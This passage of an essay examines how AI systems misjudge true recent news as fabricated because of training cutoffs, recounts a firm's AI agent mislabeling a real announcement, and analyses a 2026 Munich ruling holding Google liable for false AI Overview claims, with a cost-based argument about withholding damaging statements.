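A language model learns from text collected up to a certain date, so a true report of a later event can look invented. DeVerna and colleagues call this the "breaking news problem". It may explain some of ChatGPT's difficulty with true headlines, which were generally more recent than the false ones.

Newer models have the same problem if they judge from memory. *We Called a Real Release a Hallucination* (Churchill, 2026) describes a news filter at Workloft Labs that picked out an Anthropic announcement about AI agents operating laboratory equipment. Anthropic reported that one agent had cut the time needed to relock a quantum computer's laser from 150 seconds to 6. A separate AI agent assessed the filter's choices and called the story a probable hallucination. The firm opened Anthropic's page and found that the announcement was real and two days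 old.

Workloft had seen this before, when a panel of AI judges unanimously rejected a recent research finding because the models treated its dates as being in the future. Telling the judges the current date stopped these mistakes. This is one firm's account and gives no error rates, but it shows why a vote among several models may not help. If all the models' training data ends before the event, their agreement adds very little evidence.

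Changing the detector's threshold won't help much, because a model without current sources may give a surprising true story and an invented one the same score. Searching for the story usually helps, although there may be no reliable page in the first minutes after an event. Old pages can also seem to disprove new facts, so automatic rewriting can replace a correct version number with an outdated one. Giving the older information with its date would be safer.

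For breaking news, withholding the AI answer does little harm if the links lead to good reporting. Marking a true report as false is much worse, because the headline experiment suggests that some readers will stop believing it. A checker that finds no current source should at most label the claim unconfirmed.

### The Munich ruling

On 28 May 2026, a regional court in Munich ruled on AI Overviews that had linked two related publishing companies to subscription scams (LG München I, 2026). The overviews appeared when someone searched for the name of the publishers' online shop together with the German word for "scam", which Google's search box suggested. They wrongly connected the publishers to other companies. None of the pages the overviews linked to made that connection, and the first source, a law firm's warning, didn't mention the publishers.

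The court held Google directly responsible because the overviews were Google's own statements, written in new words and going beyond the linked pages. It issued an interim injunction against most of the disputed claims, with a fine of up to €250,000 for each violation. *Who Speaks When the Algorithm Speaks* (Vetrugno, 2026) also describes the ruling as interim. Google said it would appeal, and the ruling was not yet final in June, according to the news report *German court holds Google liable for fake AI answers*.

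Google argued that users could check the links and knew not to trust AI blindly. The court replied that a company is not excused for a false statement because users can disprove it, and that overviews would be much less useful if people had to check every link. The court also found that Google could compare an overview with the pages behind it, which is what a grounding check does. According to The Decoder's *Landmark German ruling declares Google's AI Overviews are Google's own words* (2026), Google says its overviews are designed to "reflect" information already on the web. A grounding check would test whether they do. It should have caught the invented connection between the companies, but it might have passed the liver test ranges.

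The ruling leaves open whether a search engine must check such statements before anyone complains. The publishers had complained on 2 February, and they told the court that a search eight days later still produced a similar answer. A credible complaint should lower the threshold for withholding a claim, because the claim is then more likely to be wrong and ignoring the error would have worse consequences.

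The added cost applies to damaging statements about identifiable companies and probably people, not to film trivia. Suppose that withholding a true scam warning does users 20 units of harm and showing a false one does 100. A search engine should then withhold any warning that is more than 17% likely to be false. If legal costs bring the total for a false warning to 1,000 units, the threshold falls to 2%, and the search engine would withhold even a warning that is 97% likely to be true.

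Some of those warnings would have saved people money, and dishonest companies could file complaints to have them removed. The links would remain, but a user who sees no warning may not open them. A false accusation would harm the search engine, while most of the harm from a missing warning would fall on its users.
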